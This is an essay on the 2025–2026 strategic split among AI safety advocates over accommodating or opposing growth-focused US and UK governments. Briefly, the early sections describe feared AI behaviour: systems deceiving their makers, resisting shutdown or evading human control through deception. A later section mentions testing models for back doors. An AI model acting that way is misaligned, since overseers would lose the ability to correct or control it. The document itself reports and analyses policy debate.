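# Accommodation or opposition: how AI safety advocates divided over strategy after governments turned to AI opportunity, 2025–2026

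## The advocates and the change of government policy, to early 2025

In 2023 the governments of the United States and the United Kingdom treated the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter for their top leaders. By the middle of 2025 both had put growth and international competition first. The change divided the people who had spent years warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. Some wanted to keep working with officials, using whatever language they now preferred. Others thought that only public pressure would restrain the companies building AI.

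The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* uses "AI safety" broadly, to mean any technical measure, policy or guideline that reduces the risks of AI to humanity. Those risks range from a hiring program that marks down women's résumés to a pathogen designed with AI's help. The advocates in this dispute worry mostly about engineered pathogens and less familiar dangers.

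### What the advocates fear

Developers train advanced AI systems on data rather than writing rules for their behavior, and they cannot reliably predict what a system will do in a new situation. Several companies hope to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. If such a system had aims its makers did not intend, it might deceive them or resist shutdown, and people might be unable to regain control. Many advocates think this could end in human extinction, though they disagree widely about how likely that is. They also fear that people could misuse AI, for example to build biological weapons or oppress a population. Opponents often call the advocates "AI doomers", a name the advocates dislike, according to OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024*.

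Some advocates are academic researchers, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report. Others work at AI companies or think tanks. The Center for AI Safety does research and has a separate lobbying arm. Encode Justice organizes young people. PauseAI holds protests and wants a pause in developing more capable general AI systems. Much of their funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

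### Working through experts and officials

Until about 2024 most of these people played what Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* called an "inside game". They took jobs in AI companies, government departments and think tanks, and argued for caution from there. This was a reasonable strategy because the subject was technical and a few companies and officials made most of the important decisions, so a well-briefed adviser could hope to achieve more than a small protest. Some also feared that mass campaigning would make AI a partisan issue, as climate change had become in the United States. Temperament was another factor. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said in 2024 that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", and that her group's protests were often very small. The research group Social Change Lab later described most of the field's advocacy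 as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy".

In Washington, AI safety advocates sought influence by placing people in government. The Horizon Institute, which started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, put fellows into government offices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Many AI safety advocates and donors belong to it.) In October 2023 Bordelon, in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, counted more than a dozen AI fellows on Open Philanthropy salaries in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article suggested that this network might be crowding out other worries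 about AI and helping the leading AI companies with ties to it. Lazzaro (2023), retelling the story in Fortune, wrote of "covertly wielding influence". The advocates' access was thus already drawing criticism when it began to bring them influence.

It first produced results on October 30, 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). Only a few of those tasks dealt with catastrophe. The most important drew on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Under *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), the Commerce Department had to collect reports on any AI model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. For models trained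 mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters, capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, also had to report them. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

Developers had to report three kinds of information:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process
- who held the model's "weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they guarded them against theft
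- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

The presidential order's definition of a dangerous model gave three examples. Two were models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or with powerful cyberattacks. The third, a model that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", was the advocates' central fear.

The reporting rule was still modest. Companies had to give the government their test results, but they did not have to pass any test, and the rule gave officials no power to stop a release.

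Two days after Biden signed, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where it launched the AI Safety Institute, a government team that tests advanced models. The institute recruited skilled staff from the leading AI companies, and other countries, including the United States, set up their own institutes. A second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024. The European Union's AI Act, passed the same year, included testing and transparency requirements that, according to Transformer, safety advocates inside the regulatory bodies had championed.

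It is hard to say how much of this the advocates caused. Chatbots had alarmed many politicians who had no contact with Open Philanthropy fellows. But the advocates had people and proposals ready by then, and that surely had some influence. The policies they won were weak in form. Any later president could cancel an executive order, and a summit declaration was not binding. Only the EU had passed a statute, and by late 2025 was preparing to weaken and delay it.

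### The fight over SB 1047

A state law would have been harder to undo. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener of California introduced one, SB 1047, with the support of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Economic Security California Action was a progressive group with other interests, and it wanted a public computing cluster for academics. A supporter of the bill recalled in Astral Codex Ten that someone made a deal to combine the two sets of demands. The main provision would have required companies to run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train.

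The bill passed the state Senate almost unopposed, but some of the most influential people in Silicon Valley then came out against it, The Nation (2024) reported that August. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, asked whether it would end California's technology industry. Others in the industry, notably Elon Musk, supported the bill, and the legislature passed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, after what Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, called an intense lobbying campaign. Newsom feared the bill would harm innovation. He also warned in his veto message, quoted in The Hill, that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

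The fight over SB 1047 left the advocates with more enemies and a worse reputation in the industry. A critic writing in Techdirt's *2024* portrayed them as a top-down movement funded by a few effective altruist donors. Leicht, in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, thought the politics of safety-focused policy might have worsened irreversibly, and that the veto could give political cover to governments elsewhere that preferred not to regulate AI. The bill's sponsors, in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), conceded a setback but said the bill had brought AI safety to the front of a national movement.

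All of these people had a stake in the argument, and none of them measured anyone's opinion. The bill won majorities in both houses of the legislature in the state where most leading AI companies are based. The advocates had lost the support of the governor and much of the industry, but not clearly that of legislators or voters. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected the debate to continue in both the states and Washington.

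### The turn, January to June 2025

Britain moved first. On January 13, 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The government had commissioned it from the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford the previous July, according to the UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). Ministers agreed to take forward all 50 of Clifford's recommendations, and the UK government (2025) described this as "a marked move from the previous government's approach". In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Starmer (2025) promised twenty times as much public computing power and faster planning permission for data centers. He praised the previous government for founding the AI Safety Institute but said, "We shouldn't just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market". He also said Britain would "test and understand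 AI" before regulating it.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which canceled a batch of Biden's "harmful" orders, according to the White House's notice to Congress, *House Document 119-28* (2025).

On January 23, 2025, Trump signed an order replacing Biden's order on AI. The new order makes it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025) and does not contain the word "safety". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend or rewrite anything that hindered the new policy. They had 180 days to produce an action plan.

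On February 11, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the Paris summit that followed those at Bletchley and Seoul, which the French hosts had already renamed the AI Action Summit. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, and that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that the loudest calls for regulation often come from companies that already dominate the market, so when such a company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. Politico had made a similar complaint in 2023. Near the end, Vance conceded that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". More than 60 nations signed a joint statement, but the United States did not, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the speech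 as a needed change from the earlier summits' focus on safety.

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said that the institute's work "won't change". It would study the use of AI in weapons, cyberattacks and crime, but not bias or freedom of speech. The government also announced a new agreement with the AI company Anthropic on using AI in public services.

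On June 3, 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The center would continue testing models under voluntary agreements with companies, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

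Observers disagreed about how much the new names meant. Carvao (2025) saw the American name as a sign of a real change of priorities, away from long-term risk and toward speed. MacKenzie, writing in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing under another name.

The British government still acknowledged the advocates' concern after it renamed its institute. Ten days after the change, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, cited Bengio's report, and called the institute critical to dealing with these risks. In the United States, Lutnick's statement has nothing comparable, and his examples of risk are all cases of people misusing AI. The reporting duty that had supported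 the American institute's work was gone, and testing now depended on companies' consent. Testing stayed a low priority until 2026, when the administration partly reversed course in response to a powerful new Anthropic model, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes.

Part of the new administration's objection to "safety" was to the work on civil rights and fairness associated with it, rather than to concern about catastrophe. Biden's order had covered civil rights and equity as well as the testing of dangerous models. Vance made freedom from "ideological bias" one of the four main points of his Paris speech, and briefly mocked image generators that had drawn George Washington as black. The German Marshall Fund recounts that in March 2025 the US standards agency told its partner scientists to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills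 it expected of them. Some advocates could therefore hope that officials objected to the causes grouped with AI safety, and might still listen to a case about weapons or national security.

### The terms of the dispute

Both countries now had what can be called an opportunity-first government, one whose stated AI priority is growth, adoption and winning a technological race, and which treats safety rules as a possible obstacle. *Accommodation* means seeking influence by working with such a government, on its priorities and in its language. For example, the German Marshall Fund advised European officials to present joint work with Washington as a matter of cybersecurity, children's safety or catastrophic risk, and to avoid the label "AI safety". *Opposition* means using campaigns, protest, elections or lawsuits to put public pressure on the government or AI companies to change course.

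Accommodation can give advocates *access*, the chance to meet, brief, advise or work for the people who make decisions. But it may require them to give up *candor*, which here means telling officials and the public the full risk they believe in, including human extinction, and the policy they think it requires. If an adviser talks about extinction to an official who has just applauded Vance, there may be no second meeting. But an adviser who keeps getting meetings by never mentioning it may leave the official uninformed about what matters most.

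*Complicity* is sharing responsibility for a harmful policy or project by serving it, taking its money or lending it credibility. Advocates had worried about complicity in AI companies well before they worried about it in government. They used the word "safetywashing" for a company pointing to its safety researchers while it builds ever more powerful models.

Many organizations showed tendencies toward both accommodation and opposition. The Center for AI Safety published research while its lobbying arm fought much of Silicon Valley over SB 1047. Encode Justice described itself as a mass movement of young people but spent 2024 helping to steer a bill through a state legislature.

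## Early 2025: the case for working with the new governments

Many advocates expected AI to match human experts within a few years, which put the decisive period inside Donald Trump's term. The core of the case for accommodation was that any federal tests, rules or research on dangerous AI in that time would have to come from his administration, even though it had just announced its lack of interest. It was less clear what the advocates could offer the administration and which of their demands they should drop.

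### Why the old briefings stopped working

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, published *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* on February 17, 2025, six days after Vance's speech in Paris. He first explained why safety advocates had succeeded early on. In 2023 politicians knew little about AI and were happy to admit it. Few people could explain it well, so experts could promote cautious policies while explaining the technology. His main example was Rishi Sunak, who met prominent safety advocates several times as British prime minister, then founded the AI Safety Institute and hosted the Bletchley summit.

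By 2025 officials knew more about AI and, Leicht thought, believed they knew more than they did. Few still wanted a neutral explainer. They had also learned which side the experts were on. An aide could look up an expert's position on SB 1047 with one search, and a Republican would see a request for testing rules as something the other party had wanted the year before. Advising on AI had become ordinary lobbying, so advisers needed some way to make politicians care.

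Leicht found no such leverage. Polls showed that people liked the idea of safety rules, but AI safety did not appear among the issues they said mattered most to them. Opponents of the rules could appeal to issues voters did care about, such as the economy, bureaucracy and American power.

Democrats showed little sign that they would keep pushing for AI safety until they next won a majority. They had hardly reacted to Vance's speech and had not campaigned on Biden's AI policies. Safety policy was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", in Leicht's phrase, but Democrats did not care about it enough to pass it when they won.

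Another possible route was what American commentators call Secret Congress, the bills that both parties pass quietly because few voters are watching. Leicht argued that this works only for measures that carry little political risk. If a bill is easy to attack, one party has a reason to publicize it and score points. Many of the advocates' proposals were easy to attack because they conflicted with deregulation and could look like a concession to China.

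Leicht also did not think the advocates could wait for an accident to change the politics of AI, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. AI "could go well up until it goes really badly", and the first serious accident might be a catastrophe.

### What to offer instead

Leicht's essay was mostly about mistakes to avoid. A week later, in a sequel in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, he suggested that a more varied set of organizations could take more risks and would be harder to discredit all at once.

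A more practical answer came from Jess Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*. Whittlestone advises on AI at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. One path she recommended was to treat a government's interest in AI safety as fixed, and look for policies that would reduce the danger while serving a goal the government already had:

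- Using AI to develop vaccines would appeal to ministers who want growth and innovation, and would also help against an AI-designed pathogen.
- Testing institutes would help officials spot useful applications and foreign threats as well as dangerous abilities.
- Preparing for an AI-assisted cyberattack on power or water systems would make sense whatever one thinks of extinction, and would build the capacity to notice signs of something worse.

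Whittlestone insisted that the other benefit be real and that advocates not "shoehorn in" safety measures on false pretenses. She also wanted people to keep arguing that the risk was important, and to draft stronger laws in advance for a time when governments might want them.

This is the strongest form of accommodation because it does not require anyone to mislead an official. A minister who funds vaccine research gets that research, and has no reason to feel cheated on learning of the adviser's other fears. But this approach works only where the two sides' interests overlap. None of Whittlestone's examples would stop a company from training a system it could not control, though a testing institute might detect such a system.

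### From "safety" to "security"

The easiest concession for advocates was to change their vocabulary. By February 2025 many thought they should learn "to speak Republican", and some wanted to present AI safety as AI security, as the British government had just done by renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Leicht thought that rebranding AI safety as AI security would fail if the demands stayed the same. He imagined Saul, a well-known head of AI safety, returning to Congress as Paul, head of AI security. Paul would still want limits on models that anyone can download and still warn about loss of control. If someone asked how security differed from safety, he could not admit that he had changed the word because Republicans preferred "security".

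Leicht argued that a new name could signal a new agenda, but that the agenda had to change first. Advocates had already added export controls and secure data centers to it without losing their reputation. They now had to decide what to remove. He suggested they consider dropping their warnings about an AI arms race and about treating AI as a matter of national security, since these were hard to reconcile with a pitch based on national security. In May he added in *Threading the Needle* that obvious political opportunism could hurt AI policy with both parties.

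Safety and security mean different things. A reader who commented on Leicht's essay wrote that safety is about the harm we might do to others, and security about the harm others might do to us. Security easily covers stolen models and terrorists with engineered pathogens, but it does not easily cover a system that escapes its American developer's control unless officials come to see the system itself as an adversary, as this reader hoped they would.

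Another reader compared the situation with the American debate over banning nuclear tests in the 1950s. Scientists who wanted a ban for moral reasons found they had to support nuclear deterrence to have any influence. Equally qualified scientists then disputed their technical case, and the ban's supporters lost some of their standing as objective experts. The comparison raises a doubt about accommodation, since accepting the government's premises did not protect these scientists' authority.

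### Victories to refuse

Leicht also warned against what he called politically poisoned wins, meaning successes that would damage the advocates' reputation more than they reduced the risk. He thought such wins might come from fighting for the strictest possible enforcement of whatever rules survived from 2023 and 2024, in Europe or through the safety institutes, or from backing broad state AI bills or starting another fight like SB 1047. They might also come from joining forces with people who opposed AI for other reasons, such as industries worried about jobs or environmentalists fighting data centers.

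Each of these would get the safety movement blamed for other people's mistakes. If a sprawling state law drove three start-ups away, opponents would cite it in the next fight over regulation. Leicht thought the possible gain was too small to justify that risk, since a law in Texas was unlikely to affect how superintelligence turned out. He suggested that advocates might even distance themselves publicly from such bills.

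This advice is less convincing than the diagnosis. Leicht wanted advocates to save their political capital for a better fight but did not say what that fight would be, and nobody in the administration had offered one. Texas is also the easy example, because most of the leading companies are in California, where a state law would reach them directly.

### What inside work gave up and what it gained

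The Horizon Institute's fellowships are the clearest American case. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others in the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. Horizon's profiles describe two fellows who worked on export controls, which restrict the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. One was at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Many effective altruists support these controls because of China's military ambitions and what they see as its weak safeguards on research. Security hawks support them too, so this was one of the few demands that advocates did not have to reframe for Republicans.

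Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. It would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying top chips, and senators added it to their version of the annual defense bill. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the act.

Horizon gave up any agenda of its own in return for these placements. It takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for their views, and lets the host offices direct its fellows' work. Some fellows have published criticisms of the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. The institute could therefore promise its funders well-placed people, but not particular policies. The approach also had a substantive drawback, because chip controls are part of the race with China that many advocates want to calm.

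The policy results were poor. Anthropic wrote to the new administration urging it to keep Biden's export controls, but the administration rescinded the rule restricting chip exports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce later authorized G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. A fellow in a senator's office could help with a bill but had little influence over decisions like these.

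CAISI, the renamed US institute, is a second case. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed it, and MacKenzie reported that the group's president, Brad Carson, praised the center's focus on security flaws and model testing and urged lawmakers to give it enough resources and authority. Supporting the center also meant accepting duties that were awkward for safety advocates. The U.S. Department of Commerce made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government and told it to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, where the obvious targets included European rules that safety advocates had championed.

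In return, the advocates kept CAISI, a federal team that tests advanced models. Its tasks included searching foreign systems for back doors and other covert, malicious behavior. Methods that reveal hidden behavior in a Chinese model should also help with an American one, so some work relevant to loss of control could continue as work on foreign threats. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, mostly a program for building AI faster, gave CAISI a role in testing models for national security risks and supported research on controlling AI systems.

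By 2026 the center also had Republican defenders. Senator Ted Budd wrote in *CAISI Letter* (2026) that the ability to evaluate and monitor advanced AI would "only become more critical", and copied in the White House chief of staff. It is unclear how much the advocates' welcome contributed to any of this, since officials worried about China had their own reasons to keep the center.

In Britain, advocates gave up less by working with the government. Whittlestone thought safety advocates and a growth-minded government could both support the British institute's work. The renamed institute dropped its work on bias and freedom of speech but kept testing models, and ministers still acknowledged dangers from the models themselves. This was a good trade for people who worried mainly about extinction, partly because the abandoned work mattered more to other people. The advocates still did not get a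 law, and companies faced no new duty to pass the institute's tests.

### Sacks's attacks on the "doomers"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made this approach harder. At first he argued mainly that the advocates had been wrong. In August 2025 he wrote that AI models still could not set their own goals, needed constant prompting and checking, and were improving amid healthy competition between companies. He called this good news "that the Doomers did not expect", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

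In October Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", by which he meant that Anthropic was scaring officials into writing rules that would help it against competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark was sincere and that the two men had a real disagreement about the technology. Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that in November Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could lose America the AI race, according to Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*.

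Accommodation did little to protect safety advocates from criticism of their funding. An adviser who stops talking about extinction still cannot easily change who paid for their fellowship. In September 2025, Leicht wrote in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that senior officials were watching where safety funding went and readily dismissed advice they could trace to the main donors.

Republicans had complained about this before Sacks did. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies about their use of a law that lets outside institutions lend staff to the government, and named Dustin Moskovitz, the largest donor. Ben Buchanan, an official hired under that law, told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

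The clearest casualty was Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher whom the Commerce Department chose to lead CAISI in April 2026. The administration pushed him out after four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, citing the Washington Post, attributes his removal to the White House learning that he had worked for Anthropic. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had served in the first Trump administration, resigned in July.

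Burns may have lost the job more because he had worked at Anthropic than because of his views. Anthropic had its own quarrel with the administration, which forced the company to disable a new model over security concerns in June 2026, according to Sy and Hudgins in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*.

At lower levels of government, access held up well. Horizon's advertisement on MisuJob describes fellows in the White House and several federal agencies, and a 2026 cohort of 35, its largest yet. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship* (2026) shows that the program was still recruiting for the executive branch that July and had added a senior fellowship for experienced people who might advise top officials.

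Sacks had left the White House by then for a presidential science council. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a new openness in Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised concerns about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector. The advocates' access had survived the attacks, at least for technical staff, but Wiles seems to have changed her position because of the new model's power and Bessent's concerns.

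### Should the advocates build a movement?

On September 3, 2025, Leicht argued against giving politicians a reason to fear the voters, which was the obvious alternative if quiet work inside government achieved so little. Two weeks later, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they told the general public that AI could cause human extinction.

His first objection was that a movement needs a fixed demand, while the right policy on AI keeps changing. If people had marched in 2023 for a halt at the level of GPT-4, or for rules triggered by a set amount of computing, their demand would already have been unworkable. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union could unite very different people because it had a single demand. AI safety also has no public measure of success. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits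 and still measure progress by the number of deaths, but nobody can observe the risk of extinction going down.

Leicht expected such a movement to drift toward more popular complaints about technology companies, jobs or the environment. Politicians could then satisfy it with an AI law that did nothing about catastrophic risks.

He also thought a movement would spoil the support that already existed. Public feeling had just helped persuade 99 senators to reject a ban on state AI laws, and it worked because senators believed it was spontaneous. If donors paid to organize it, opponents could call it fake. Respectable policy groups would suffer too. Research on the radical flank effect, the help or harm that a cause's most confrontational members do to its moderates, suggests that moderates can benefit if the public sees them as clearly separate from the radicals. Leicht doubted that the public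 would see AI safety groups that way when they shared funders. He preferred narrow organizations with their own constituency, such as Encode (formerly Encode Justice), a youth group that had campaigned on AI-generated images of child abuse.

This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in February, when he counted the lack of vocal public support among the movement's main weaknesses and warned against alliances over jobs. In September he thought public support was probably not the bottleneck, and he recommended groups that worked on labor and copyright. The Senate vote may have changed his view of the public. He might also say that a labor group speaks for its own members and does not pose as a safety movement.

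The best reply starts from his own diagnosis that officials have stopped listening to neutral experts and see no votes in the issue. If he is right, protecting the experts' reputation will not make officials act. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI make this case in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They imagine an expert from ControlAI, a group that briefs legislators on extinction risk, convincing a member of the European Parliament who then does nothing, because she would lose something by acting and no voter has asked her to. They say something close to this happened in Brussels in 2026, when the Green member Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support.

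PauseAI responds to the problem of changing policies by keeping one simple demand, a pause enforced by treaty, and treating the people who support it as a constituency for any serious safety policy. To prevent drift, it binds its national chapters to a charter and can withdraw their right to use its name. This gives it some control over its members, but none over the wider anti-AI feeling that worried Leicht.

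Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer in spring 2026, in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that Congress would legislate on AI one way or another and that organized groups would decide what the law contained. If safety advocates stayed out of politics, he argued, their concerns would be left out. He considered this a greater danger than drift. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on AI risk, asked the people working behind closed doors, "how's it going? You're stuck."

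Sherman's own career shows why they were nervous. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language.

McCoy and Sherman had a good answer to Leicht's point about political incentives, but they had not shown that extinction could mobilize people. Transformer cites a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic in which extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. A large movement would probably form around jobs, children and data centers, much as Leicht predicted. McCoy accepted this and wanted advocates to join the movement anyway. Leicht conceded to Transformer that there was a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and that he did not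 know how to close it.

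## 2025 to spring 2026: the case for telling officials the full risk

Insiders could most simply close the gap between themselves and everyone else by saying what they believed. But many people who worked with governments feared they would lose their access if they spoke so openly.

### One briefing, given two ways

Suppose a think tank adviser has half an hour with a junior minister. The adviser believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone if companies built it soon, and that only an international ban would prevent this. He also wants more money for the government's testing institute, because he thinks it would help a little.

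He could give a soft briefing. He describes a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a pathogen, and asks for the money. The minister already worries about bioterrorism, so she agrees and invites him back in the autumn. Over the summer she approves a data center for a company that openly hopes to build superintelligence, and nothing in his briefing gave her a reason to hesitate.

Or he could tell her bluntly that companies are trying to build systems nobody knows how to control, that he expects this to end in disaster, and that he wants a treaty to stop it. He could add that more testing would help in the meantime. She may decide he is a crank, in which case the institute loses an advocate and her next briefing on AI may come from a company's lobbyist. But she may instead ask how sure he is and who agrees with him, and remember the answers when the data center application reaches her desk.

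The choice depends on how often a blunt briefing ends an adviser's relationship with a minister, and on how much more the minister would do if she knew the full risk. Suppose the soft briefing has an 80% chance of leading to further meetings and the blunt one 40%, and that only ministers who keep meeting the adviser act on his advice. The blunt briefing is still better if a minister who knows about the risk would do more than twice as much to reduce it. An adviser who mainly fears pathogens should probably give the soft briefing, since the minister can fund vaccines without hearing about superintelligence. The soft briefing does very little for an adviser who wants a ban, even if it leads to many more meetings, because no minister will propose banning something she has never heard of.

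### Soares's argument for courage

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argued that advisers greatly overestimated the downsides of being blunt. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was warning about superintelligence long before the term was widely known. He was promoting his book with Yudkowsky at the time and asked readers to order it, so he was not a neutral judge of how well blunt language was being received.

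He thought listeners will treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. He described a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern anyone raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that the real worry was AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

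Soares used "courage" to describe the content of a statement, not its tone. Saying "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" was courageous if the speaker believed it. Talking about terrorists and bioweapons was cowardly if the speaker mainly feared superintelligence. It was also cowardly to argue that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention if the speaker thought the chance was large. Soares thought courage was compatible with good manners and cooperation. An adviser can tell a senator that he doesn't have to agree, and offer to work with him in the meantime on goals they share. The dilemma is therefore less severe, because a blunt adviser can still ask for the testing money.

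His main evidence was the response to advance copies of the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Almost everyone they reached through a distant personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, took the subject seriously, and most endorsed the book. Cold emails to celebrities mostly went unanswered, and most AI workers and elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would in public.

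These results are better evidence about retired generals and economists than about people in office. A retired official risks little by endorsing a message. The members of Congress, whom advisers actually had to persuade, behaved much as cautious advisers would have predicted. They were willing to listen to the message but would not agree with it publicly. Still, their willingness to listen is some evidence against the fear that officials would shut out a blunt adviser.

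Soares also reopened the argument over SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. He had advised the drafters, some of them his friends, to be much more explicit about extinction and to write stricter rules. One friend concluded from the veto that a slightly weaker bill might have passed, while Soares concluded that politicians had never understood what the bill was for. Senator Ted Cruz talked about losing to China, and Vance about protecting big companies from competition. Soares asked why the sponsors were asking for annual reports if they really thought everyone might die. He admitted that the veto was consistent with both explanations. His friend later found the book's endorsements surprising, but was still not sure that more courage would have helped in 2023.

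Some readers agreed with Soares about shame but not about confidence. One pointed out that an adviser who doesn't believe everyone will die can say with equal conviction that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Another warned against treating a disputed belief as obvious, because listeners then feel stupid and keep their objections to themselves. That seems right, and it matters in a briefing, because an official who never voices her doubts will probably still have them afterward.

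### Missing information and dishonesty

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the lobbying strategy of the campaign group ControlAI, made a harsher case in February 2026. He divided the work of changing a politician's mind into getting attention, giving information, persuading and prompting action. He thought persuasion was the easiest part, and ControlAI mostly skipped it, because lawmakers want to stay alive like everyone else. But they lacked information, and most of those ControlAI met had never heard of superintelligence or of the warnings that AI companies' chief executives had signed.

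He complained that most policy organizations behaved as if lawmakers had already heard the case and needed coaxing. They worried about respectability and the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose without being dismissed as extreme. Before ControlAI adopted Alfour's strategy, experts had told the group that it could not talk to politicians about extinction, and some had recommended focusing on current issues.

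Alfour blamed what he called "the Spectre", a habit in the AI safety community of finding sensible alternatives to telling people the truth. A technically minded person can test models for dangerous abilities, a donor can fund that work, and a policy expert can join a think tank that rarely mentions extinction. He argued that although each choice is easy to defend, together they meant the public and its leaders heard about the danger ten years too late.

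He was making a practical claim and a moral one, and they need different evidence. The practical claim is that officials mainly lack information, so telling them the full risk works. If that is true, the dilemma mostly disappears, because advocates lose little access by being candid. The moral claim is that someone who believes in extinction risk and works on AI policy is being dishonest unless he makes that belief very clear, even if every official who hears it ends the meeting.

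The moral claim is strong when the softer reason is a pretext. An adviser who wants a testing institute because of superintelligence, but tells the minister he wants it because of bioterrorism, has misled her. The claim is weaker when he gives reasons he really holds but leaves out others. Whittlestone's rule that the other benefit must be real is meant for this case. The strength of the claim also depends a good deal on what the official has asked. Someone advising on vaccine research has no duty to explain superintelligence, but if a minister asks what she should worry about in AI, she will reasonably assume that the answer includes what worries the adviser most.

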